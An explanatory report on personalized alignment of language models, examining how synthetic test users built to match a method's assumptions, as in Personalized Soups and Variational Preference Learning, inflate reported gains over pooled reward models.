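# Synthetic users built to fit the method in tests of personalized AI alignment

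## Personalized reward models and the users they are tested on

Personalized alignment is a branch of machine learning that tries to make an AI language model respond to each user as that user would like, instead of giving everyone the response that suits people on average. A typical method infers a person's preferences from their earlier choices between responses, then adjusts the model's scores or responses to fit. To test such a method, researchers need users whose preferences differ. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that academic papers have mostly relied on synthetic users, whose choices come from a rule, a scoring function or a second language model playing a part. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (October 2026) still uses synthetic users, taking them from handwritten profiles and their choices from an automated judge.

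The designer of a synthetic population decides how its users differ from one another. If they differ in exactly the way the method assumes people differ, a high score is partly a result of that decision. The size of this effect depends on what the method assumes and how the designer made the users.

### Reward models and the pooled average

The usual way to fit a language model to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they like better. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how much people would like that response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the choices but relies on the same statistical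 assumption as the reward model.

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for turning scores into choices. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of responses A and B to the prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores does not change the probability. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

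Nothing in the formula refers to the person who chooses. A pooled model is a reward model or language model trained on everyone's choices together, with no information about who made them. It treats disagreement between people as if it were noise in one person's judgement. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two groups of users, one that likes detailed responses and one that likes concise ones. If the groups are equally large, the detailed response wins half of the comparisons. Equal scores fit that win rate best, so the pooled model scores the two responses the same, even though every user prefers one to the other.

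When the groups differ in size, the pooled reward model favors the larger one. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a pair of responses in the training data, the pooled model gives each response a probability of winning equal to its share of the votes. If 70% of users always want the longer response and 30% always want the shorter, the model gives the longer one a 70% chance of winning. That prediction is off by 30 percentage points for each user in the majority and by 70 for each user in the minority. The language model then learns to produce whatever scores higher, so the minority always gets long responses.

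When a prompt has more than two candidate responses, though, the pooled model only approximates majority rule, because it must give each response a single score that serves in all its comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting order follows the Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. In a made-up population, 60% rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But A beats each rival 60% of the time, for an average of 60%, while B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%, so the pooled model scores B above A.

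Choices also record which response a person prefers but not how much the difference matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose customers are well off and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on customer feedback teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, which helps most customers slightly and hurts the poorer ones a great deal.

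### What personalized methods assume about users

A personalized reward model adds the user u to the score of a response y, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), and the Bradley-Terry rule applies to each person separately. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, note that training a separate reward model on each person's choices would in theory be the best solution if everyone supplied enough data. Hardly anyone does, so a method with thirty choices from a new user must also draw on other people's choices, which requires an assumption about how one person's tastes relate to another's.

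The simplest assumption is that users fall into a small number K of types, and that users of the same type share the same scores. The method learns K reward functions and then learns which one applies to each user.

Mixtures of prototypes relax this. In *PAL* (2024), Chen, Rege and colleagues start from the ideal point model, an old idea in psychology: responses and people are points in one space, and a person prefers whichever response lies closer to their own point. They then place each user somewhere between K prototype points,

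a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

where the p's are the prototypes, and the weights w belong to the user, are never negative and add up to one. Somebody with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 sits near the first prototype but leans towards the second. Li and colleagues offer a similar option, in which a user's vector is a weighted combination of vectors that all users share; if every user puts all the weight on one vector, the discrete types return.

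A user's reward can also be a weighted sum of base rewards, r(x, y, u) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y). This approach mixes the scores themselves, and each base reward r₁ to r_K is a complete scoring function. The users in PersonalLLM, a synthetic dataset that Dong and colleagues describe, are weighted sums of existing reward models. A prototype mixture can also take this form. In one of the two versions of PAL, a user's score for a response is linear in the weights, so it is a weighted sum of K base rewards that the method learns.

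The least restrictive option is a learned latent vector, as in Variational Preference Learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues. Nobody names the types or dimensions. One network compresses a handful of the user's choices into a short list of numbers, and a second network uses that list to score responses. This still assumes that a few numbers are enough to describe a person's tastes and that a few choices are enough to find those numbers. All four families also assume that the description of a person, whether a type, a set of weights or a vector, stays the same from one prompt to the next.

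The assumption matters most for users new to the model. Chen and colleagues distinguish accuracy on seen users, whose choices were in the training data, from accuracy on unseen users, who appear only at test time. Their method keeps the prototypes fixed for an unseen user and fits only the weights. If nobody in the training data resembled that user, there may be no weights that fit them well.

### Why researchers made their own users

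Testing these methods requires data that shows who made each choice, which early preference datasets seldom had. Kirk, Liu and colleagues say that HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the conversation collections Chatbot Arena and WildChat lack stable user identifiers or much information about the user. Without an identifier, researchers can't group one person's choices together, so they have nothing to personalize to.

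In other datasets, disagreement between annotators was lost before publication. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two of them. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with high disagreement. With those restored, annotators diverged on 24% of its pairs. In the second dataset, MultiPref, they diverged on about 39%. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as complexity, length or ambiguous prompts, so carelessness is a poor explanation for most of them.

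The datasets that kept annotator identifiers tended to cover few people or a narrow task. The Reddit TL;DR dataset records which worker compared which summaries, and Dong and colleagues used the five workers with the most annotations. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of the pairs, but the majority vote still matched each worker's own choice 81% to 87% of the time. A perfect personalized model could therefore have beaten the majority vote by only 13 to 19 percentage points.

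Instructions to raters have a similar effect. Raters who all apply one company's definition of a good response will agree more than if they followed their own taste, and Chen and colleagues complain that such rigid rubrics "wash away heterogeneity".

Researchers therefore made synthetic users. Poddar and colleagues say they did so because few public datasets contain divergent preferences. Synthetic users also cost little, answer as many questions as the experimenter likes, and have known preferences against which to check what a method has recovered. Dong and colleagues, who also use synthetic data, cite Balog and Zhai's argument that a simulation need not be perfect to help people develop better algorithms. That seems right, at least for testing whether a network can recover hidden types at all, because a synthetic population can be built to contain them.

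### PRISM, the main real alternative

The main dataset of real people's preferences for this purpose is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid research participants. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and the behaviour they wanted from an AI model. They then talked to language models drawn from a set of 21. Participants chose the subject of each conversation, which was sometimes anything they liked, sometimes something important to them, and sometimes something people around them would disagree about. Up to four models responded to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what a good response was.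 The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile.

The data does contain the disagreement that personalization needs. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found clusters of practically identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", and preferences still differed within these clusters. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being the favourite among the four shown.

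PRISM is still a hard dataset to learn individual preferences from. It has about five conversations and 46 ratings per person, and Dong and colleagues judge it too small to model individual annotators effectively. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people hardly ever rated the same pair of responses, so researchers cannot simply count how often participants disagree. The sample is English-speaking and skews white, Western and educated. A newer dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,000 comparisons from five countries, according to Kirk, Liu and colleagues, but most of the methods in question predate it.

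### Matched synthetic users

Matched synthetic users are artificial users whose preferences come from the structure the tested method assumes. The match can vary in closeness, and it can hold in some respects but not others.

A test matches a method in mathematical family when the users' choices come from the same kind of formula that the method fits. For example, a designer might give every user a weighted sum of eight reward functions, then test a method that also fits weighted sums but has to learn the base functions and the weights. The method can still get these wrong, but the test leaves out people whom no fixed set of weights describes, such as someone whose priorities shift from week to week.

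Users match a method in dimensions when they differ on the same attributes that the method has separate components for. If the designer makes users who differ in how much expertise, how much information and what style they want, and the method trains one component for each, then it does not have to learn what people disagree about. With real users, learning this may take most of the effort. Li and colleagues object to predefined dimensions on the ground that nobody can list in advance all the ways users' preferences vary.

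Finally, the number of user types a model allows for may match the number in the synthetic population. A model with room for two types can represent each one separately if the population has exactly two. If the population has thirty types, or no distinct types at all, the same model must group together users who differ. Experimenters know the right number when they create the population, but have to guess it when they use real data. The test on synthetic users doesn't measure how much a bad guess would hurt the model's performance.

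In practice, test users can match a method in some of these respects but not others. If a latent-vector method is tested on two types of user without being told that there are two or what distinguishes them, the users match it only in family, because it can represent the two types as two points in its latent space. A good score there is stronger evidence than the same score from a method that was given the attributes and the number of types in advance. In both cases, accuracy on matched users shows whether a method works as designed when its assumptions hold.

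### How three numbers set the size of the gain

Matching explains why a personalized model can do well on synthetic users, but not why it often beats the pooled model by such a wide margin. The following example, which is this report's own arithmetic and not a published result, shows where the margin comes from.

Suppose two types of user disagree on a share d of response pairs, and the larger type makes up a share p of the users. Each recorded choice has a probability e of being flipped, through inattention or a change of mind. The pooled model predicts the majority's choice on each pair, and the personalized model is given each user's type. How much more accurate is the personalized model?

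On the pairs where the types agree there is nothing to gain: both models are right with probability 1 − e. On the disputed pairs the personalized model is again right with probability 1 − e. The pooled model is right with probability 1 − e for the larger type, but for the smaller type it predicts the wrong side and is right only when the choice has been flipped, with probability e. Its accuracy on disputed pairs is therefore p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Subtracting this from 1 − e and multiplying by the share of disputed pairs gives

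accuracy gap = d(1 − p)(1 − 2e)

| Disputed pairs (d) | Larger type (p) | Flipped choices (e) | Personalized accuracy | Pooled accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 90% | 74% | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 75% | 72% | 3 |

In every row, the personalized model correctly identifies the user's type and predicts that type's choice. The gap falls from 50 points to 3 only because the population changes. The formula is a special case of what Dong and colleagues call the room for personalization, the difference between a non-personalized model's accuracy and the users' own consistency.

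The designer of a synthetic test chooses all three numbers. The designer can raise d by giving users opposite tastes or by dropping the pairs on which they agree. In P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset with opposed preferences on expertise, informativeness and style, at least some users disagree on every pair, which Dong and colleagues attribute to how the dataset was built. Poddar and colleagues filtered the agreed pairs out of one of their test sets. The designer sets p by choosing how many users to assign to each type. The value of e is zero whenever a fixed rule or scoring function makes the choices, because the same user then answers the same question the same way every time.

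Real values are harder to find, but there is some evidence. The rates of 39% and 24% in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 probably overstate d, because each pair had at least three annotators and one dissenter could be enough for the pair to count. The evidence for e comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues, who had participants both rate and rank the same four models in one sitting. The two orders had a Kendall's tau of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the favourite was the same in 68.8% of cases. If one ignores ties and treats the rating and the ranking as independent and equally noisy readings of one true preference, a tau of 0.57 corresponds to an e of about 0.12. This rough conversion is again the reference's own, and people may well be less consistent over months than within an hour, but it suggests that 0.25 is on the pessimistic side. With an e of 0.12, the gap in the fourth row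 of the table would be between 7 and 8 points, still far below 50.

The formula also favors personalization by assuming that all disagreement is between the two types of user. If only half of the disputed pairs divide users by type, and type doesn't predict users' choices on the rest, the personalized model has an advantage only on the first half, and the gap halves, from 5 points to 2.5 in the fourth row. The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found make such a reduction likely. Length came up in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they labelled and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and many of these could well reflect a lasting preference for long or short responses. But two other causes seem unlikely to depend on a user's type. People had read an ambiguous prompt differently in 20% and 22% of cases, respectively, and 14% and 24% involved an error that annotators can miss or weigh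 differently.

The pooled model may also do better than the formula allows. Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled choices can infer some of what a user is likely to want from the prompt alone. This can't happen in a synthetic dataset where every user judges the same prompts.

The formula also assumes that the personalized model knows each user's type, but the model has to infer it from a few choices. If it picks the wrong type for a share m of the users of each type, the gap becomes d(1 − p − m)(1 − 2e). With a majority of 70%, a method that misclassifies one user in ten loses a third of its advantage over the pooled model. At three in ten it is no better than the pooled model, and above that it is worse.

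## Personalized Soups: users defined by three named dimensions

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) builds its method and its test users from the same six short descriptions of a good response. It trains a separate language model for each description and tests the result on simulated users who each want three of the six. The method receives a user's three preferences directly, rather than inferring them from earlier choices, and has to satisfy all three in one response.

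### Six preferences, six models

The descriptions form three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | One preference | The opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student could easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

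Each simulated user holds one preference from every row, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For example, one user wants a friendly, thorough response that a child could follow, while another wants a short, unfriendly one that only a specialist could follow.

No person's choices entered the training data. For each preference, a language model, Tulu-30B, was instructed to follow that preference and wrote two responses to each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 then picked the one that fit better. Jang and colleagues added a neutral response and a negative one, and always ranked them below the other two. GPT-4 therefore decided only one of the four comparisons per prompt used to train the reward model, and the researchers fixed the other three in advance. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 prompts to train one copy of a smaller model, Tulu-7B, for each preference.

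### Merging the weights

To serve a particular combination, Jang and colleagues take the three matching models and average their parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Researchers call such an average a soup. If θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the parameters of the three models, the merged model has

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃

where the weights w add up to one. All three models started from the same Tulu-7B, with parameters θ₀, so each can be written as θ₀ plus the change Δ that its training made. With equal weights the formula becomes

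θ = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / 3

The merged model therefore gets a third of each change, and where two changes move a parameter in opposite directions, they partly cancel. A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, so the merged model is not guaranteed to write text that is a third expert, a third concise and a third friendly. Jang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which merged models combined the abilities of the models they were made from.

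Merging is attractive because it requires little training. With n dimensions and two options on each, there are 2ⁿ combinations but only 2n models to train. Ten dimensions would give 1,024 combinations and need 20 models. The paper's main baseline, Prompted-MORL, is a single model trained on every combination, with the three preferences written into the prompt and the average of three reward scores as its training signal. When Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, the number of combinations rose to 16. They had to retrain Prompted-MORL on all 16, whereas the soup needed only two new models. The soup still won 59% of its comparisons with Prompted-MORL, excluding those GPT-4 judged a tie.

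### The simulated users and the scores

The test used 50 open-ended prompts from the Koala evaluation set. Jang and colleagues edited some of them to remove wording that already asked for a certain kind of response. With eight simulated users per prompt, each pair of methods had 400 comparisons. GPT-4 judged the two responses on one dimension at a time, giving a method 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The method with a positive total won the comparison, and the final win rate leaves out ties. Twenty-four crowdworkers judged a smaller set, with 240 comparisons for each pair of methods.

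Jang and colleagues compared the soup with five baselines. Two were Tulu-7B without further training, one with the user's preferences in the prompt and one without. The third, the general-preference model, was trained on GPT-4's judgments of which response was better in general. The fourth, the multitask model, was trained to imitate the responses that GPT-4 had picked for all six preferences. The fifth was Prompted-MORL. Jang and colleagues report the crowdworkers' verdicts as win rates in the main text and as counts of wins and losses in an appendix. The two sets of figures don't match, so the table includes both.

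| Opponent | Soup's win rate, GPT-4 | Soup's win rate, crowdworkers (main text) | Soup's win rate, crowdworkers (from the counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, unchanged | 59.9% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Tulu-7B, prompted with the preferences | 55.0% | 62.5% | 55.1% |
| General-preference model | 54.9% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Multitask model | 53.4% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Prompted-MORL | 53.0% | 43.8% | 43.8% |

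Most of these leads are small given the number of comparisons. Even if all the comparisons were independent, two equally good methods could easily differ from 50% by 6 points in GPT-4's verdicts and 8 points in the crowdworkers'. By the counts, only the lead over the unchanged Tulu-7B is clearly larger than that. The evidence for merging is weak in the comparison that matters most for the method, the one with the prompted Tulu-7B, which received the same information about the user. Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to choose which stage of training to keep, which gave the trained models an advantage over the two untrained ones.

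The scores are also low for a population this favorable to personalization. The general-preference model has no information about the user, and half of the simulated users want the opposite of any given trait in its response. A model that fully delivered all three preferences should beat it almost every time, but the soup won about 55% of the decided comparisons. The crowdworkers' verdicts also varied widely by combination of preferences. The soup won 26 comparisons and lost 3 for users who wanted simple, informative and friendly responses, but won 6 and lost 12 for those who wanted expert, concise and friendly ones. Even with the dimensions given, the merged model often failed to write text that fitted them.

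A response can also fit a user's description and still be bad. One of the test prompts asks whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. For the user who wants expert, informative and unfriendly responses, the soup produced a paragraph of taxonomic jargon which concluded that the banana would be a herb "rather than a fruit". In fact, the plant is a herb and the banana is its fruit. The paragraph met the description's requirement that only a specialist could follow it, but a specialist would reject it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which responses were more helpful in general, the general-preference model came first and the soup scored close to the unchanged Tulu-7B.

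### Raters with assigned preferences

The crowdworkers in this study almost certainly judged by preferences assigned to them rather than by their own taste. Jang and colleagues describe simulating users with each of the eight preference combinations, and they scored human and GPT-4 verdicts by the same rule. They also list 30 human comparisons for each combination and pair of methods. Twenty-four people following their own taste would be very unlikely to divide so evenly, with as many wanting unfriendly responses as friendly ones.

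When a human rater is instructed to favor the unfriendly response, the rater's choice shows which response is less friendly, but the experimenter has chosen the preference. Similarly, if a researcher asks tasters to pick the sweeter of two wines, their answers show which wine is sweeter, and perhaps how far people agree about sweetness, but not whether any of them likes sweet wine.

GPT-4 both chose between responses in training and judged the test, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4's particular idea of what counts as friendly or concise. Crowdworkers provide a check on whether ordinary readers understand those words the same way. Changing the judge changed which method ranked first. Personalized Soups had the highest average win rate with GPT-4, while Prompted-MORL had the highest with people (58.7% to 55.3% for Personalized Soups). The direct comparison between the two was too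 close to settle with either judge.

Later experiments did ask people for their own preferences. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) had 28 volunteers choose the response they preferred. Participants in PRISM-X, the experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues, also judged for themselves.

The win rates in *Personalized Soups* are a diagnostic measure, meaning they show whether the method works as designed when its assumptions hold. They support the claim that a model merged from separately trained parts can follow several stated instructions at once, at least better than a model that never received them. An outcome measure, which would show whether the method serves real users better, would have to use those users' own preferences.

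The scoring rule also assumes that preferences combine by addition. It adds three verdicts with equal weight, much as the method adds three sets of parameter changes. A user might want a response that is short, friendly and simple enough for a child to understand. If the soup's response is shorter and friendlier than the competing response but harder to understand, it wins by two verdicts to one. A real reader might say that the other two qualities are worthless in a response they can't follow. When one quality is a condition for the others, preferences can't be added this way, and the test couldn't detect such cases because nobody gave an overall verdict of their own.

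### Why expertise, informativeness and style

Jang and colleagues cite no survey or earlier study as the basis for these three dimensions. They justify them by arguing that ordinary training in effect adds up qualities most people approve of, such as being informative and kind, and so cannot represent people who want opposite things. Their example is someone who prefers concise, unpretentious responses to informative, polite ones, and they cite findings that ordinary training makes models wordy. They also want users to state their own preferences, which lets people decide how much personal information to reveal.

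These are good reasons to build a method that can handle opposed instructions, and opposed pairs are a sensible way to test one, but these reasons are not evidence that people differ in these ways. The problem is clearest in the style dimension. Somebody who dislikes a chatty, joking assistant probably wants a neutral or professional one, yet half of the simulated users want an unfriendly one. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have other preferences and may change their minds. They call their approach "declarative" personalization and say they defined the preferences in advance to compare methods.

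Designers still choose dimensions in this way. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, defines response styles on five dimensions, including formality, conciseness and technicality, each with five levels. Its designers take the dimensions from linguistic research on how language varies with the situation. This is a firmer basis, but the research describes varieties of text rather than differences between users. The designers also require the four styles for each prompt to be far apart, so large differences are again part of the design.

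### Later tests of named dimensions

Expertise and informativeness are not independent even in the text that models produce. *APM* (2026) includes a statistical analysis that groups traits of model responses by how they vary together. Verbosity and simple language fell on the same component with opposite signs (0.88 and −0.85), so wordier responses tended to use harder language. The analysis covers responses, not users' tastes, but it suggests that writing a thorough response for a child, or a brief one for a specialist, would require a model to depart from its usual pattern.

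People's preferences can also depend on the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes a study in which a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they were dining with friends, but not when dining alone. *EXACT* (2026) gives examples of preferred attributes that change with the topic. A simulated user in *Personalized Soups*, however, has the same three preferences for a question about sarcoidosis, a joke about a mouse and a Swiss holiday plan.

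Some researchers have replaced named dimensions with ones learned from data. Shenfeld and colleagues object that merging methods need predefined rewards and stated preferences, so they learn their base rewards from users' choices. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts thousands of independent directions from preference data. The paper does not examine what each direction represents, so it avoids imposing names but leaves the meaning of most directions unknown.

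A learned direction may still not help tell people apart. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this by fitting a reward model in which each user's scores depend on a shared part and a personal part. They then checked whether a user's own fitted preferences predicted that user's remaining choices better than those of another user chosen at random. The advantage was 40 percentage points for 60 synthetic personas defined by weights on ten concepts, but about zero for the real people in PRISM and Community Alignment.

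Scarce data is one possible explanation, since half of the PRISM users had 15 or fewer test pairs. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the numerical representations of PRISM's responses. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same amount of data per person. In Community Alignment, the personal part did not help even for people with at least 250 comparisons.

If these people had differed strongly and consistently on a few dimensions like those in *Personalized Soups*, the method should have produced some benefit, because it recovered that kind of structure in the personas. This inference assumes that the reward model represents the relevant qualities in a form the method can use, and Eldagla and colleagues do not rule out preferences that are weaker or encoded differently. PRISM is also poorly suited to detecting preferences about length. According to Kirk,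 Liu and colleagues, its models were instructed to keep responses under 50 words, so participants who preferred long, thorough explanations had little chance to show it.

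## Variational Preference Learning: users who each value one attribute

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the 2024 method of Poddar and colleagues, infers a user's preferences from a handful of their earlier choices, whereas *Personalized Soups* is given a description of what the user wants. VPL's test users therefore fit the method less closely than the simulated users in *Personalized Soups* do, but they are simpler. In the two larger tests, each user always picks the response that scores higher on a single attribute, such as honesty.

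### From a few choices to a personal score

VPL trains two networks together. The first, the encoder, takes several choices by one user, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. It returns a probability distribution over the user's latent vector, z. The distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance for each number in z. The variance is small when the choices clearly indicate one kind of user and large when they could fit several.

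The second network, the reward model, takes a new response and a value of z drawn from the encoder's distribution, and returns a score r(x, y, z). The Bradley-Terry rule turns these scores into choice probabilities as before.

For the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues use a pretrained language model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The encoder processes each pair of embeddings separately and combines the results into one distribution. In the tests based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, z has 512 numbers, far more than the model needs to separate two or four types of user. Each labelled pair appears several times in training, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices. Poddar and colleagues found this repetition essential with larger datasets.

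Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the recorded choices averaged over every possible z. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of this kind, so Poddar and colleagues maximize a lower bound on its logarithm, a standard technique called variational inference. In simplified notation, and with the weight β that they add in practice, the objective for one user is

E[log P(y | A, B, z)] − β · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

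Here y is the user's recorded choice between A and B, q is the encoder's distribution for that user, and E is the average over values of z drawn from q. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, the same for every user.

The first term measures how well the model predicts the user's choices. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90%, the term is log 0.9, or about −0.11, and at 50% it is about −0.69. The encoder can raise this term only by putting information into z that helps predict the same user's other choices.

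The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, each number in z with mean μ and variance σ² adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the divergence. This is zero when μ is 0 and σ² is 1, which is to say when the encoder returns the prior and z carries no information about the user. Anything specific to a user therefore has a cost, and β sets the price. The penalty also keeps the vectors of different users in the same region, which matters when developers train a personalized model on values of z drawn from the prior.

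Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for one of their language datasets and to zero for the other two. With β at zero, the loss doesn't penalize the encoder for storing information about the user, and the encoder can shrink the variance until z is almost a single point. The scores on those two datasets are evidence that a network can infer a useful vector from a few choices, but they provide little evidence about the part of the method that handles uncertainty.

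### Pet lovers and attribute maximizers

For Pets, the smallest language dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Every test pair consists of two sentences about different animals. The two kinds of user both like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. They therefore disagree on one of the six possible comparisons between two animals. Pets (Full) includes all six comparisons, while Pets (Divergent) includes only dogs against cats.

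The encoder receives one to four earlier choices. According to the appendix, these always compare dogs with cats, so a single answer is enough to identify the user. Pets therefore tests whether the two networks work, and Poddar and colleagues describe it as a didactic test.

The other two datasets come from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues build simulated users from these attributes, much as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done. UF-P-2 has one user who always picks the more helpful response of a pair and another who always picks the more honest one. UF-P-4 has a user for each of the four attributes.

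Few real people resemble these users. Almost everyone wants both helpfulness and honesty, and people who disagree about a response usually weigh such qualities differently or find different things helpful. The honesty user would choose a slightly more honest response even if it were useless. The users' choices also follow GPT-4's scores, so the model learns to predict GPT-4's ratings on one attribute at a time.

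Most UltraFeedback pairs do not separate these users, because a good response tends to score well on every attribute. For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues therefore removed every pair on which the two users agreed or either user's scores were tied, leaving about 4,000 of 64,000 pairs. For UF-P-4, they removed the pairs on which all four users agreed and then each user's own ties, leaving about 7,500 pairs per user. They did this so that a model would have to represent divergent preferences to do well, and because questions on which everyone agrees reveal nothing about the user.

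The choices given to the encoder come from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for the GPT-2 models and 16 for Llama 2, a larger model. Each UF-P-2 user chooses within eight of these pairs, and each UF-P-4 user within two to eight. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a short survey that a new user fills in before the model adapts.

### How filtering produces the gap

These are the accuracies of the GPT-2 models, meaning how often a model gave the higher score to the response the user preferred:

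| Test set | Pooled model | VPL | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (Divergent) | 63.27% | 100% | 36.73 |
| Pets (Full) | 94.92% | 100% | 5.08 |
| UF-P-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% | 24.91 |
| UF-P-4 | 53.48% | 61.49% | 8.01 |

The two versions of Pets have the same kinds of user and the same sentences, and VPL scores 100% on both. But its lead over the pooled model is seven times as large on Pets (Divergent), because that version leaves out the pairs where everyone agrees, which the pooled model can get right.

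The accuracy-gap formula, d(1 − p)(1 − 2e), gives the size of this effect. These users never contradict themselves, so e is zero and the gap is d(1 − p). On Pets (Full), d is one in six, so the gap would be 8.3 points if the groups were equally large. Poddar and colleagues say their datasets are imbalanced, and a gap of 5.08 points implies that the larger group makes up about 70% of the users. With the same split, the gap on Pets (Divergent) should be 30 points, but the pooled model did somewhat worse than always siding with the majority. Distributional preference learning, which estimates how scores vary across users but has no information about the individual, reached 70.62%, almost exactly the majority's share.

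In UF-P-2, both users label every remaining pair and always disagree, so d is 1 and p is 0.5. The pooled model's accuracy must therefore be close to 50%, however strong the language model is. Its score of 49.84% is a result of how Poddar and colleagues selected the pairs. When they used Llama 2 instead of GPT-2, the pooled model scored 47.17% and VPL scored 76.41%, in a single training run.

In UF-P-4, three of the four users can prefer the same response, so a pooled model can learn the majority preference. This is probably why the pooled model scores slightly above chance.

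The 25-point lead in the table applies only to the 4,000 deliberately chosen pairs that survived filtering, about 6% of the original 64,000. Without filtering, if all the other pairs offer nothing to gain, the formula gives a gap of about 3 points for two equally common users, even if the personalized model makes no mistakes. This estimate is slightly too low, because some of the removed pairs were ties, which a test would normally leave out. But even if half of the 64,000 pairs were ties, the gap would only be about 6 points.

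Filtering out pairs on which everyone agrees is reasonable for testing whether the encoder can tell users apart, since those pairs don't help distinguish them. But it makes the accuracies a poor guide to how often a user would notice the difference.

### Errors about the user and errors about the response

VPL can get a pair wrong in two ways. It can misidentify the honesty user as the helpfulness user, or it can identify the user correctly and then mispredict which response GPT-4 scored as more honest. An experiment in the appendix helps separate these errors. Poddar and colleagues trained both models only on the choices of UF-P-4's honesty user, so there was only one preference to learn. The pooled model scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%.

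With one shared preference, d is zero and the formula predicts no gap. The experiment confirms that VPL's extra components do no harm when there is nothing to personalize. It also gives a rough ceiling on accuracy, because a GPT-2 model that doesn't have to identify the user still gets almost a quarter of the pairs wrong. VPL's 74.75% on UF-P-2 is close to that ceiling, so most of its errors there probably don't come from failing to identify the user. VPL achieved about nine tenths of the possible gain over the pooled score.

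On UF-P-4, VPL obtained only about a third. The ceiling comes from one of the four users and may not hold for the others, so these fractions are approximate, but the difference is large. One likely reason is that the four users' preferences overlap. Honesty and truthfulness are similar attributes, and Poddar and colleagues note that some questions in the UF-P-4 pool cannot be used to tell two of the users apart. VPL did much worse on four partly similar users than on two who disagreed about everything, and real people are surely more like the four.

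### Identifying a user from eight answers

The fixed pool makes it easier to identify users in UF-P-2. The two users disagree on every question in the pool, so one answer would be enough to tell them apart, and each user gives eight. Because the same questions recur, the encoder can also memorize which answer the honesty user gives to each question, without learning what makes a response honest in general.

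Poddar and colleagues simulated less reliable users by flipping some of the answers given to trained models' encoders at test time. VPL still beat the earlier methods with 25% of the answers flipped, and longer surveys made it more robust. With 50% flipped, the answers carry no information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the pooled model.

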